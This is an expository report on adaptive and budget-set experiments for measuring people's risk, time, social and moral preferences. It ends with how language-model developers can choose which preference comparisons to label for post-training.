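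Each hypothesis in DOSE is a combination of numbers that describes a person. One number represents their attitude to risk. Another, λ, represents how much a loss matters to them compared with an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 dislikes losing $5 twice as much as they like winning it. People with a λ above 1 are loss averse, and those with a λ below 1 are loss tolerant. Another number represents how reliably the person chooses the option they value more, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. DOSE can therefore estimate how prone each person is to mistakes and give less weight to the answers of those who make more.

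The usual alternative is a price list, in which a person chooses between the same lottery and each of a series of rising sure amounts, and the researcher records where they switch. Chapman and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with 10,000 artificial participants and in the survey itself.

| | DOSE | Price lists |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in simulation, risk aversion | 15% | 37% |
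| Average error in simulation, loss aversion | 15% | 36% |
| Correlation between surveys six months apart, risk aversion | 0.45 | 0.26 and 0.29 |
| Correlation between surveys six months apart, patience | 0.47 | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Median time | 115 seconds | 259 seconds |

The simulated errors are for 20 DOSE questions; with ten, the error was 21 per cent. The times aren't quite comparable, since the DOSE time covers the questions about risk, while the other covers the instructions and first price list about patience.

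These comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the questions, because DOSE questions are simpler than price lists and the analysis allows for mistakes. A better test of adaptation used data from 120 students who had each answered 140 questions of the same type in earlier laboratory experiments. Chapman and colleagues used DOSE to choose the order in which they analysed each student's answers. After 20 questions, the estimates differed from those based on all 140 by 12 per cent on average, compared with 21 to 22 per cent when the order was random. With random ordering, it took about 50 questions to get as close as DOSE did with 20. The answers and the analysis were the same in both cases, so this difference is due to the choice of questions.

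More accurate measurement can change what researchers conclude. In the survey, the correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability was −0.21 when measured with DOSE, but only −0.04 with the price lists. The price lists also showed a clear negative correlation among people whom DOSE identified as consistent, so respondents' mistakes had probably hidden it. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a later paper on the method, also attributes the stronger correlation to reduced measurement error.

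The survey's main finding was that 53 per cent of Americans were loss tolerant, with a median λ of 0.98, whereas economists had usually assumed about 2. The method doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when other researchers used DOSE with 439 people in laboratory and student samples, only 10 per cent were loss tolerant and the median λ was 1.99. Earlier studies had mostly used students, who resemble the more loss-averse part of the population.

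### Menus of more than two options

Adaptive experiments can also use budget lines. In a common test of patience, people divide tokens between an earlier and a later payment, and a token might be worth 20 cents today or 25 cents in five weeks. Most people put all their tokens on one date. Such a choice shows only whether the exchange rate offered is above or below the rate at which they would switch dates. A fixed series of budgets may never include a rate close to that switching point.

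In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, Imai and Camerer (2016) let a computer choose the dates and exchange rates. They treated each budget line as a menu of 101 options and took their prior from three earlier experiments. In their 20-question online experiments, the adaptive procedure gave much more precise estimates than questions that didn't depend on earlier answers. The advantage was clearest in the middle of the experiment, so adaptation is most useful when there is time for only a few questions. Participants often jumped from one end of the line to the other between questions because the computer kept tilting the line to find where they would switch.

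Imai and Camerer ranked budgets by a measure called EC2 (equivalence class edge cutting) instead of mutual information, because a measure related to mutual information was too slow in their early simulations. Suppose someone guesses the hypothesis at random, picking each one with its current probability. In Imai and Camerer's version, EC2 is the amount by which a budget is expected to lower that person's chance of being wrong. With three equally likely hypotheses, the chance starts at ⅔. If people choose without mistakes, {(7,4), (5,5)} lowers it to ⅓ on average, and the menu that separates all three hypotheses lowers it to zero.

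EC2 was designed for choosing between theories. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* points out that experimenters can test only a few of the possible gambles, and that some gambles distinguish between theories of risky choice much better than others. In *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019) used EC2 to pick gambles that would distinguish between six such theories. For each theory, they grouped the patterns of answers that people following it could give if they made mistakes. They then imagined a line between every two patterns from different groups. Ruling out a pattern cuts its lines, and the method picks the question likely to cut the most. Because no lines join patterns within a group, the method doesn't select questions to distinguish between different mistakes by people who follow the same theory.

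Ray and colleagues could reliably classify most participants after 30 choices as following either expected value (the average payoff) or one of two versions of prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and misweigh probabilities.

### Does the procedure find the right answer?

Laboratory successes don't prove that an adaptive procedure will eventually find a person's preference. Drake, Payró and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiments*, give conditions under which one does. Their method, BACE, chooses each menu by its mutual information. They show that it converges considerably faster than standard experiments with randomly generated menus. When people don't make mistakes, it reaches the fastest rate possible. (With pairs, no procedure can on average do better than halve the remaining uncertainty with each answer, as the experimenter did with the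 doctor.)

BACE also avoids a bias in estimates of average preferences. Suppose half of a company's workers value working from home at $10 a day and choose reliably, while the other half value it at $2 and choose erratically. The true average is $6. If a researcher fits one model to everyone's choices, the estimate will be too high, because the reliable workers respond more clearly to changes in pay. BACE avoids this by estimating each person's preference separately and then taking the average.

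Drake, Thakral and Tô used an adaptive experiment to study flexible work. Low-wage workers have much less freedom than others over where and when they work, but the amount workers would give up for flexibility varied little with their wages. This suggests that low-wage workers don't have less flexibility simply because they value it less. Other researchers can run similar experiments with the *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment (BACE)* software, which connects to common survey platforms.

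All of these experiments plan only one question ahead, which isn't always best. In the earlier example, the pair that separates the selfish chooser was worth 0.48 bits at first and 0.53 after the person chose (7,4). A question can therefore be worth asking partly because it makes the next one more informative, but planning one question ahead doesn't count this benefit. An advantage of EC2 is that there is a proven limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible sequence of questions.

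Planning further ahead matters more when questions differ in cost or when one question restricts the next. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, build a tree of possible questions and answers several steps deep and choose the first question of the best plan. In tasks such as locating a source when each measurement had to be close to the last, their method gained more information than existing ones and needed modestly more computing.

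### When the true hypothesis is missing

Mutual information is a good way to choose the next question only if the model used to compute it is right. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) states this condition when it describes the method as optimal one step ahead.

If a person is resentful and would choose (5,5) over (6,9), an experimenter who considers only the selfish, total and fair hypotheses may never find out. Choosers of all three types prefer (6,9), so she will calculate that offering {(6,9), (5,5)} would give her 0 bits of information. The procedure will therefore never select the question that would expose her mistake, and she will become more and more confident that the person is fair as she asks other questions.

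Chapman and colleagues reply that a wrong model affects which questions people get, but the answers are still usable, so researchers can fit a different model afterwards. In one simulation, they chose questions using the wrong formula for utility. The estimates of risk aversion ranked people almost as accurately as with the right formula, and their correlation with the true ranking fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. When they fitted three different formulas to the survey data, the share of loss-tolerant people ranged only from 46 to 53 per cent.

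This is reassuring about similar formulas, because questions that are informative under one will usually be informative under the other. It doesn't help with the resentful chooser, since later analysis can't recover answers to questions the experimenter never asked. She could guard against such gaps by drawing a few questions at random from all possible menus and checking whether her favoured hypothesis predicts the answers.

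A poor prior is usually a less serious problem. In the data from the 120 students, a prior that treated all values as equally likely led DOSE to choose questions almost as well as a prior based on the students' own estimates did. But an experimenter can't simply assume that a large number of answers will make the prior irrelevant. Statisticians often justify a prior by a theorem that its influence fades as data accumulate, and the standard version of that theorem assumes independent observations. *Bernstein–von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) points out that adaptive data don't meet this condition, since each question depends on earlier answers.

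### Answering to get better questions

When the questions are fixed, carrying out one randomly drawn choice, as Sippel did, gives people a reason to answer honestly, because lying can only lead to a worse outcome if that question is drawn. In an adaptive experiment, an answer also affects later offers, so someone who prefers a sure $4 to a lottery might choose the lottery, hoping that the next question will offer a larger sure amount.

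Chapman and colleagues concede that adaptive experiments generally don't guarantee honest answers, but they consider the problem small in practice. To profit from lying, participants would need to realise that the questions adapt and work out how. Even a risk-neutral person who could foresee every later question in a ten-question sequence would earn only about 8 per cent more than one who took the best option each time. Ray and colleagues found that their procedure was hard to manipulate and saw no evidence that participants tried. These arguments are less convincing when people face the same procedure many times and can learn how it responds.

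One remedy is to draw the question that counts for payment from all possible questions, after the sequence has ended. If the person has already answered it, the earlier answer stands, and if not, they answer it then. Lying no longer improves the offers that might count. But each answer is less likely to affect the payment, so people have less reason to think carefully about it.

### Tired participants

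When the experimenter can't confidently predict a person's choice, the person may also find the options about equally attractive. This becomes more likely towards the end of an adaptive sequence, because the procedure has found roughly where the person is indifferent. People may get tired of such questions or stop caring about them.

Mutual information already accounts for some of this, since it is lower for menus where the model predicts many mistakes. Short sequences and simple options also help. Each DOSE question about risk had only one lottery, with equal chances, and at least one amount was zero. People with low cognitive ability answered about as quickly as people with high ability, but took 34 seconds longer on price lists. Fewer than 6 per cent of participants chose the same side in all ten questions about risk, and leaving out the fastest respondents barely changed the results.

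But these checks can't show that people make mistakes at the rate the model assumes. If they become more careless as the questions get closer, the experimenter will trust the late answers too much. Ten questions also give only a rough measure of how reliable someone is. That measure's correlation between the two surveys was just 0.22, about half the correlation for risk aversion.

Repeating a question would help measure a person's reliability, because two different answers to the same question are direct evidence of a mistake or of indifference. An adaptive procedure that also estimates reliability will eventually repeat questions on its own, once its estimates of the person's other characteristics are precise enough. Chapman and colleagues prevented DOSE from repeating questions, although they suggest that allowing repeats would measure consistency better.

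Adaptive sequences also make it harder to compare people's raw choices. In the DOSE survey, only people who had already accepted unfavourable lotteries saw very unfavourable ones, and they often accepted those too. A reader who looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that Americans like very unfavourable lotteries as much as mildly unfavourable ones.

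## Can budget sets measure moral and social values?

Experimenters have mostly used adaptive designs to measure attitudes to risk and delay, where people trade one sum of money for another. Generosity, political priorities and moral judgements have no market prices, but an experimenter can set a price, meaning a rate of exchange, between any two things a person cares about, such as their own income and a stranger's.

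### The price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) set such prices in the sharing experiment described earlier by changing how much a token was worth to each person. The 142 economics students divided tokens eight times, and another 34 did so eleven times. None knew which student would receive the tokens they passed on. A token was worth between one and four points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point paid 10 cents. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and carried it out.

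Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth one point if she keeps it and three points to another student if she passes it on. She then gives up a third of a point for each point the other student receives. If kept tokens are worth three points and passed tokens one, she gives up three points for each point the other student receives. The selfish, total and fair choosers from the start of the report would divide the tokens as follows, with payoffs written as (own points, other's points).

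| Value of a token | Selfish | Total | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if kept, 3 if passed | (40, 0) | (0, 120) | (30, 30) |
| 3 if kept, 1 if passed | (120, 0) | (120, 0) | (30, 30) |

The first budget separates all three choosers. The second can't separate the selfish chooser from the total chooser, because keeping everything also produces the largest total.

Real students gave less as the price of giving rose. They gave 32 per cent of their tokens on the first of these budgets and 20 per cent on the second. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that altruistic choices generally respond to prices much as purchases of private goods do.

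Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied GARP, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. Most random choosers violate GARP on the eight budgets, and 19 in 20 violate it on the eleven. Andreoni and Miller then compared each student's choices with those of the three pure types.

| Type | Exact match | Closest match | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 43 | 47% |
| Fair (equalises payoffs) | 25 | 28.5 | 30% |
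| Total-maximising | 11 | 28.5 | 22% |

(One student was equally close to two types and counts as half in each.)

A measured preference should also predict choices in other settings. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. They cooperated 20 per cent of the time. The preferences estimated from the token budgets predicted a rate between 6 and 22 per cent. That range includes the observed rate, but it is too wide to make this a demanding test.

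Using these budgets to measure values assumes that people never want to reduce someone else's payoff. To check this, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students fixed divisions of points and let them choose how much a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one division, the student had 10 points and the other person had 130. At 10 cents a point, they would earn $1 and $13. At 6 cents, they would earn 60 cents and $7.80, so the student could narrow the gap only by making both of them poorer. Eight students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they had fewer points than the other person.

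The extra budgets can identify the resentful chooser from the first section, who cares about others when ahead but dislikes being behind. With a ρ of 0.8 and a σ of −0.5, the resentful chooser divides tokens the same way as the fair chooser whenever giving the other person a point means giving up fewer than four. But when the division leaves the chooser with 10 points and the other person with 130, the fair chooser makes each point worth 10 cents and the resentful chooser makes it worth nothing.

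### What fifty budgets reveal

Eight or eleven choices are too few to estimate one person's preferences precisely, so Andreoni and Miller pooled students of similar types. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected fifty choices from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. Students clicked points on budget lines on a screen, as in the Berkeley risk experiment, but one axis showed tokens for themselves and the other showed tokens for an anonymous student.

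With so many budgets, only eight of the 76 students were perfectly consistent, with no violations of GARP, and all eight always kept everything. But 41 students had an efficiency index above 0.95, and 54 were above 0.90. Random choosers averaged 0.60, as in the risk experiment, but they averaged 0.91 when they faced only eight budgets drawn by the same rule. A score of 0.91 is therefore much stronger evidence of consistency when the experiment has many budgets.

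Pure types other than the selfish one also became rare. Twenty students were selfish, but only two maximised the total and two equalised payoffs. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, about a fifth of students matched one of those two types exactly. Part of the difference may be that clicking on an exact point on a screen is harder than writing down a round number. Using only a few budgets with simple exchange rates can also make people look more alike than they are.

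To describe the people in between, Fisman and colleagues fitted this formula to each person's choices, where s is the person's own payoff and o is the other's:

U = [α s^ρ + (1 − α) o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number α is the weight on the person's own payoff, and ρ (not the ρ in Charness and Rabin's formula) describes how readily they trade one payoff for the other. At ρ = 1, the person adds up the weighted payoffs, and as ρ becomes very negative, they care only about the smaller payoff. As giving gets cheaper, someone with a positive ρ spends a larger share of the budget on the other person, while someone with a negative ρ spends a smaller share because a smaller sacrifice is enough to keep the payoffs close.

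Two people can give away the same amount at equal prices and still differ in ρ, so researchers can't tell them apart without changing the price. Fisman and colleagues estimated the formula for 45 students, after leaving out those who were selfish or too inconsistent. Twenty-four leaned towards increasing the total, 16 leaned towards reducing differences, and five spent about the same share on the other person at every price.

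For the published article of the same title, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added budgets for three people. These budgets separate how people weigh themselves against others from how they weigh two other people against each other. Someone who won't give up any money may still have firm views on how two strangers should share it. The article also added step-shaped budgets, which, unlike straight budget lines, can reveal preferences that don't fit a concave utility function.

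### Surveys with prices

Unlike with tokens, more agreement with a statement isn't always better. Someone who rates their agreement from 0 to 10 may think 7 is right and 6 and 8 are worse. A single-peaked utility function describes such a person. It has one best point, the ideal answer, and moving any answer toward that point never lowers utility.

In Avner Seror's Priced Survey Methodology, respondents answer the same questions repeatedly under different constraints so that researchers can look for their ideal point. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026), each round's budget starts from a corner of the answer space. With two questions, the corners are (0,0), (10,0), (0,10) and (10,10). Respondents use credits to move their answers away from that corner, at prices that change between rounds, and must spend the whole budget.

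For example, suppose someone's ideal answers are 7 and 6, both questions matter equally to them, and each step costs one credit. In a round that starts at (0,0) with 8 credits, the two answers have to add up to 8, and the person chooses (4.5, 3.5). An observer can infer that the ideal is higher than the chosen answer on both questions or lower on both. If it were higher on the first and lower on the second, the person could have moved along the budget line and brought both answers closer to the ideal.

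The next round starts at (10,0) with 6 credits, and the person chooses (8.5, 4.5). By the same reasoning, the ideal must be lower than this choice on the first question and higher on the second, or the reverse. Together, the two choices leave a region where the first answer is between 4.5 and 8.5 and the second is at least 4.5, and a smaller one where the first is at least 8.5 and the second is between 3.5 and 4.5. Further rounds rule out more of the possible answers.

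Seror's theorem extends Afriat's inequalities to this setting. Let x_t be the answers in round t and p_t the prices, with a minus sign for any question that starts at the top of its scale. A continuous, concave utility function with a best point at y fits the choices if and only if some numbers u and λ satisfy three conditions for all rounds s and t:

- u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)
- u_t ≤ u_0
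- u_0 ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(y − x_t)

The first condition is Afriat's. The other two treat the ideal answer y as an extra choice with the highest utility, u_0. But the λs no longer have to be positive, since people don't always want higher answers. Setting every λ to zero and every u to the same number satisfies all three conditions whatever the person answered, so this theorem doesn't provide a test by itself.

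A second theorem supplies one by adding the reasoning from the example. In every round, λ_t p_t must point towards the ideal on each question, and λ_t can't be zero unless the person chose the ideal itself. If the person never chose a candidate ideal exactly, an observer can test it by first checking that it lies in a permitted direction from every choice. The observer then checks that the choices satisfy GARP when movement towards the candidate is treated as what the person is buying.

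Choices from a concave, single-peaked utility function always pass this test for some ideal. But choices that pass don't always come from such a function, because the test examines the direction of preference only at the answers people chose. Failing the test can therefore refute single-peaked preferences, but no finite set of answers can establish them. The 2026 theorem replaces a stronger claim in *The Priced Survey Methodology* (Seror, 2024) that satisfying GARP was both necessary and sufficient for a single-peaked utility function.

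The 2024 version reported a trial in which 100 online participants answered two questions about altruism and self-interest in nine rounds. Their average efficiency index was 0.94, but random answers violated GARP only 45 per cent of the time, partly because budgets that start from different corners cross less often. The ideal answers correlated only weakly with participants' answers to the ordinary survey.

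In June 2024, 469 French respondents took a longer, 19-round version. They rated whether policies should support disadvantaged groups and whether they should support groups that contribute to the economy. On average, a single ideal could account for 82 per cent of a person's rounds. Random answers never fitted an ideal perfectly, but the average respondent's answers didn't either, so the 82 per cent needs to be compared with the average for random answers.

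The estimate for the median respondent was precise, with the best-fitting ideals covering less than 1 per cent of the answer space, but for 35 per cent of respondents these ideals fell into separate regions. Seror also placed each person's budgets near the answer they gave without constraints, which may have pulled the estimated ideal towards that answer.

The method can also estimate how much each question matters to someone, which an ordinary survey doesn't show. Left-wing voters gave the question about disadvantaged groups about 8 percentage points more weight than centrists did, although their ideal answers did not differ significantly. Putting that question first had an effect of the same size, so the measured importance depends partly on presentation.

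Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave a priced survey to 39 language models, all much weaker than current ones. Each model answered five moral questions in 161 rounds, on subjects such as lying to spare someone's feelings and using personal data without consent. Seven models were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed this test, so the result is evidence of some stable pattern, though not in most of the models. The seven models' ideal answers were all close to the middle of the scale, which doesn't distinguish balanced moral views from a preference for moderate answers.

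### Judgements about war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) treats the lives of civilians and soldiers as the two goods. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A doesn't bomb civilians, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. Participants said which outcome they felt was morally right.

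The experiment had 21 such scenarios, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for each civilian killed. Each of 1,745 American adults answered all 21 in two versions. In the basic version, the civilians opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers. In the other version, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| | Basic version | Civilians supported the war | Soldiers volunteered |
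|---|---|---|---|
| No violations of GARP, all participants | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| No violations, participants who made compromises | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| Estimated weight on civilians | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Civilian deaths predicted in the example | 2.0 million | 2.4 million | 1.1 million |

The last row comes from the formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to average answers. Under this formula, the average participant would accept more than twice as many civilian deaths when the civilians had supported the war as when the soldiers had volunteered.

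Random responders had a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152, and at most 1 per cent of them had none. Artificial participants built by pooling the real answers matched people's average response to the exchange rate, but had a median of 45 violations.

Anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time passes GARP automatically, and 367 participants did so in both versions. Most of the participants who compromised also had no violations, which is better evidence of consistency because they could easily have contradicted themselves.

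Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an unconscious system for weighing moral values. They contrast it with the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming people competes with deliberate calculation. Greene objected that his theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory still can't explain compromises that satisfy GARP.

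But a rule of thumb can produce consistent answers here too. Always sparing half of the civilians and saving half of the soldiers satisfies GARP, before rounding to whole millions, because it maximises the product of the number of civilians spared and the number of soldiers saved. Someone can easily follow this rule deliberately, without weighing one life against another. The rule can't describe the average participant, who saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. It still undermines the claim by Guzmán and colleagues that conscious reasoning can guarantee consistency only by repeating the same extreme answer.

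### Refusing to trade

Some people may reject the idea of an exchange rate between lives. According to *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of AI advisers in military decisions, certain comparisons feel like taboo trade-offs, and people resist making them explicitly. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) links this to people's desire to see themselves as moral, which generally leads them to avoid making trade-offs once they see a decision as a moral one.

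Budget sets can't distinguish a refusal to trade from a willingness to trade only at a very high rate. A participant who never sacrifices a civilian might hold that no number of soldiers could justify it, or might value one civilian as much as ten soldiers. Both would make the same choices in the 21 scenarios, because sacrificing one civilian saves at most seven soldiers. A scenario in which it saved twenty would separate them, but it wouldn't separate the first from someone who values one civilian as much as a hundred soldiers. By Afriat's theorem, any finite set of consistent choices fits a utility function in which everything can be traded at some finite rate.

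*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* (2021) describes moral obligations as thresholds: people may trade a value freely above its threshold but not below it. Researchers can test for a threshold by changing the size of the budget. Suppose someone has 40 tokens, each worth one point to whoever holds it, and gives away 20. They might want equal payoffs, or they might feel obliged to make sure the other person gets 20 points. With 100 tokens, someone who wants equal payoffs would give 50, while someone who feels obliged to provide 20 points would still give 20.

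People may also refuse to choose, which the war scenarios didn't allow. An experimenter could add an option to decline and state what would happen then, such as a coin toss between the two extremes. Declining could still mean that the person is indifferent or tired. Charging a small fee to decline would help, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay. But the fee wouldn't rule out tiredness, and some people might object to the coin toss too.

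### Hypothetical choices

The choices about war were hypothetical, and participants received $1 whatever they answered. Their high consistency suggests that they paid attention, but not that they would act as they answered, because someone who always answers as the person they would like to be also satisfies GARP.

How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Guzmán and colleagues asked for moral judgements, which they say inform behaviour without determining it. To predict behaviour, an experimenter needs choices with consequences. She could ask people to divide real money between a charity for civilian victims of war and one for wounded soldiers. She would add to the donations at different rates and carry out one choice, picked at random. Giving the same people the same budgets hypothetically would show how much the stakes change their answers. However, this experiment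 would measure how people value donations, which is very different from deciding who lives.

Opinions are harder to attach to real stakes. Seror didn't pay the French respondents according to their answers, because a survey has no correct answers to reward. Paying them for being consistent would have encouraged the behaviour the test measures. Without such payments, a low score could mean that someone has no single ideal answer, was confused or made little effort.

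Experiments state the exchange rate openly, even when the stakes are real. *The Influence of Spatial Distance* points out that everyday moral decisions don't come with explicit death counts. People may therefore accept a stated rate in the laboratory but never think of the same decision as a trade elsewhere, or refuse a trade in the laboratory that they make elsewhere without noticing.

### Being watched

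People may give money to a stranger because they care about the stranger or because they don't want to look mean. A GARP test can't distinguish these motives, and if the audience stays the same in every round, the choices show only the combined effect of the two.

To keep choices anonymous, Andreoni and Miller had students put their answers in unmarked envelopes, and the experimenters worked out the payments in another room. An assistant who didn't know what the payment envelopes contained then handed them out. When each point a student gave up was worth one point to the recipient, students gave away 23 per cent of their budgets on average. Andreoni and Miller cite two studies with stricter double-blind procedures, in which people gave only 9 and 15 per cent. This suggests that people give more when others might see their choices, but comparing separate studies can't show how much of the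 gap is due to anonymity.

A better design would randomly assign people to ordinary or double-blind conditions and give both groups the same budgets. Andreoni and Miller's framework already allows for this, because utility can depend on features of the situation, such as anonymity, as well as on payoffs. An experimenter can test GARP within each condition and then compare the estimated preferences. If the budgets include several prices of giving, she can also see whether being watched raises giving by a similar amount at every price or mainly when the price is low.

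An option to avoid the choice can also reveal this motive. Suppose a participant can divide $10 with a stranger, or take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger gets nothing and never hears about the game. A selfish person who doesn't care about appearances would stay and keep the $10, while a person who wants the stranger to have some money would stay and share it. Neither has a reason to take the $9, but someone who would feel obliged to share if they stayed does. Anonymity can't remove every such concern, because people who give in private may still be trying to think well of themselves.

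## Which comparisons should a language model learn from?

Economists who study generosity set the payoffs of every option they offer, but developers of language models usually leave the options to chance. For each prompt, they have the model write a few answers and ask a rater to compare two of them, or every pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out that answers are cheap to generate and human judgements are expensive. A developer could therefore generate many more answers and pay only for the most informative comparisons. Eight answers to a prompt, for example, make 28 pairs, and a rater might compare only one of them.

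Developers often send raters a whole batch of comparisons at once because this is easier than adapting each question to earlier answers. They then have to pick good pairs before anyone has answered.

### The information in one comparison

In the simple reward model from the first section, let w be the list of feature weights and z the list of differences in features between two answers. The difference in scores is w·z, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into p, the chance that the rater chooses the first answer. Let a be 1 if the rater chooses the first answer and 0 if they choose the second. The slope of the log probability of the observed choice with respect to the weights is (a − p)z. If p is 0.99 and the rater chooses the first answer, this slope is only 0.01z, so training on that choice barely changes the weights.

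The factor (a − p)² equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p). Multiplying the slope by itself and averaging therefore gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation says about unknown parameters:

information = p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ, the outer product, is a square table containing the product of every two entries of z. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights. (Mutual information, which earlier sections used to choose menus, also takes into account what the observer already believes.)

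For a given difference in features, the information depends only on how predictable the choice is.

| Chance of choosing the first answer | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this measure to reward models, compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about how good either player is.

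A developer shouldn't necessarily look for answers that are nearly the same. Suppose raters give accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 each.

| Difference in (accuracy, brevity) | Chance of choosing the first answer | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 50% | 4.5 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 50% | 0.005 |
| (3, 0) | 95% | 0.41 |
| (3, 3) | 99.8% | 0.04 |

The total is the sum of the diagonal entries of the information matrix. The first two pairs are both ties, but the second provides only 1/900 as much information because its options are nearly identical, and information grows with the square of the difference in features. The first pair is informative because it requires a real trade-off, like the choice between (10,10) and (14,4) in the section on adaptive questions.

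Even so, a developer who collected only pairs like the first would learn whether one feature matters more than the other, but not how much either matters. A rater with weights of 1 and 1 chooses each answer half the time, and so does a rater with weights of 5 and 5. Replacing one of two such pairs with the (3, 0) pair lowers the total information but lets the developer estimate both weights.

Statisticians have several ways to account for this when scoring a whole set of comparisons. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is zero if the comparisons leave any combination of weights undetermined. The determinant is 0 for two (3, −3) pairs and about 0.91 for one (3, −3) pair and one (3, 0) pair. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted score difference.

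In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that D- and G-optimal designs consider only how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose a reward model estimates that the answers in one pair differ in score by 3, give or take 2, and those in another by 0.1, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but it already shows which answer is better, so Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. Their design divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its score difference and tries to minimize the largest ratio. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and simulated data.

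However, the number of labels needed to settle a comparison grows with the inverse square of the score difference, so a near-tie with a difference of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels as a difference of 1. If the two answers are almost equally good, a language model that gives the slightly worse one does little harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the answers correctly, not just find the best one. That is a good reason for collecting labels for near-ties if developers want the ranking itself, but a weaker one if they only want a better language model.

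### Aiming at the trained model

Han and colleagues judge a set of comparisons by the language model that results from training on it. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it infers an answer's reward from how much training changes the answer's probability. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied difference in reward is β log 4, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model.

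Their design problem starts with a pool of answers to each prompt. A design gives every pair of answers to the same prompt a probability of selection. The developer draws n pairs with these probabilities, asks raters to label them and trains the model. The best design is the one whose trained model has the highest expected value of

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

For any trained model, the shortfall from the best achievable value is exactly β times its average divergence from the best model. If Δ is the error in the trained model's parameters and is small, the shortfall is approximately

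(β/2) × ΔᵀIΔ

The matrix I measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to each parameter. In the linear case, it is the covariance of the features among the answers the best model would give, so an error in a feature's weight does little harm if that feature hardly varies among those answers. A method that tries to estimate every reward accurately would still use labels to reduce such errors.

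A second matrix, Σ, describes the comparisons. In the linear case, it is β² times the average of zzᵀ over the pairs in the design. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels and under their assumptions, the shortfall is very likely to be at most

(C/n) × tr(IΣ⁻¹)

where C is a constant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, which applies to any way of training a model on the labels. The best design, up to constants, is therefore the one that makes tr(IΣ⁻¹) as small as possible.

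A small example shows how this differs from a D-optimal design. Suppose β is 1 and each available pair differs by one unit in either accuracy or tone, but not both. Among the best model's answers, accuracy has a variance of 9 and tone has a variance of 1. If a share s of the labels goes to pairs that differ in accuracy, the criterion is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). It is lowest, at 16, when three quarters of the labels go to those pairs. A D-optimal design doesn't depend on the variances, so it splits the labels equally, which gives 20.

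Nobody knows the best model in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate both matrices from the starting model. They prove that this works nearly as well if the starting model is close enough to the best one. The developer can then choose the whole batch before seeing any labels.

The factor p(1 − p) doesn't appear in Σ. The proof assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits, so no choice is completely predictable, and it absorbs the remaining differences into the constants. The criterion is therefore good at finding pairs that differ in useful ways, but it ignores how evenly raters split on them. It treats a pair on which raters agree 99 per cent of the time the same as an equally varied pair on which they split evenly, although the first carries a 25th of the information.

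### How well do the designs work?

Han and colleagues used simulated raters with known rewards in their first experiments. Designs based on the starting model did almost as well as designs based on the best model, which only the experimenters knew. Comparing the answers that the starting model was most likely to give did badly, and in one experiment more labels hardly helped.

| Experiment | What the method chose | Alternative | Result |
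|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with 12 features | Pairs from 16 answers to each of 200 prompts | Dope, a 2024 design method | Shortfall 4–44% smaller |
| The same simulation | The same | ActiveDPO, run as one batch | Shortfall 58–61% smaller |
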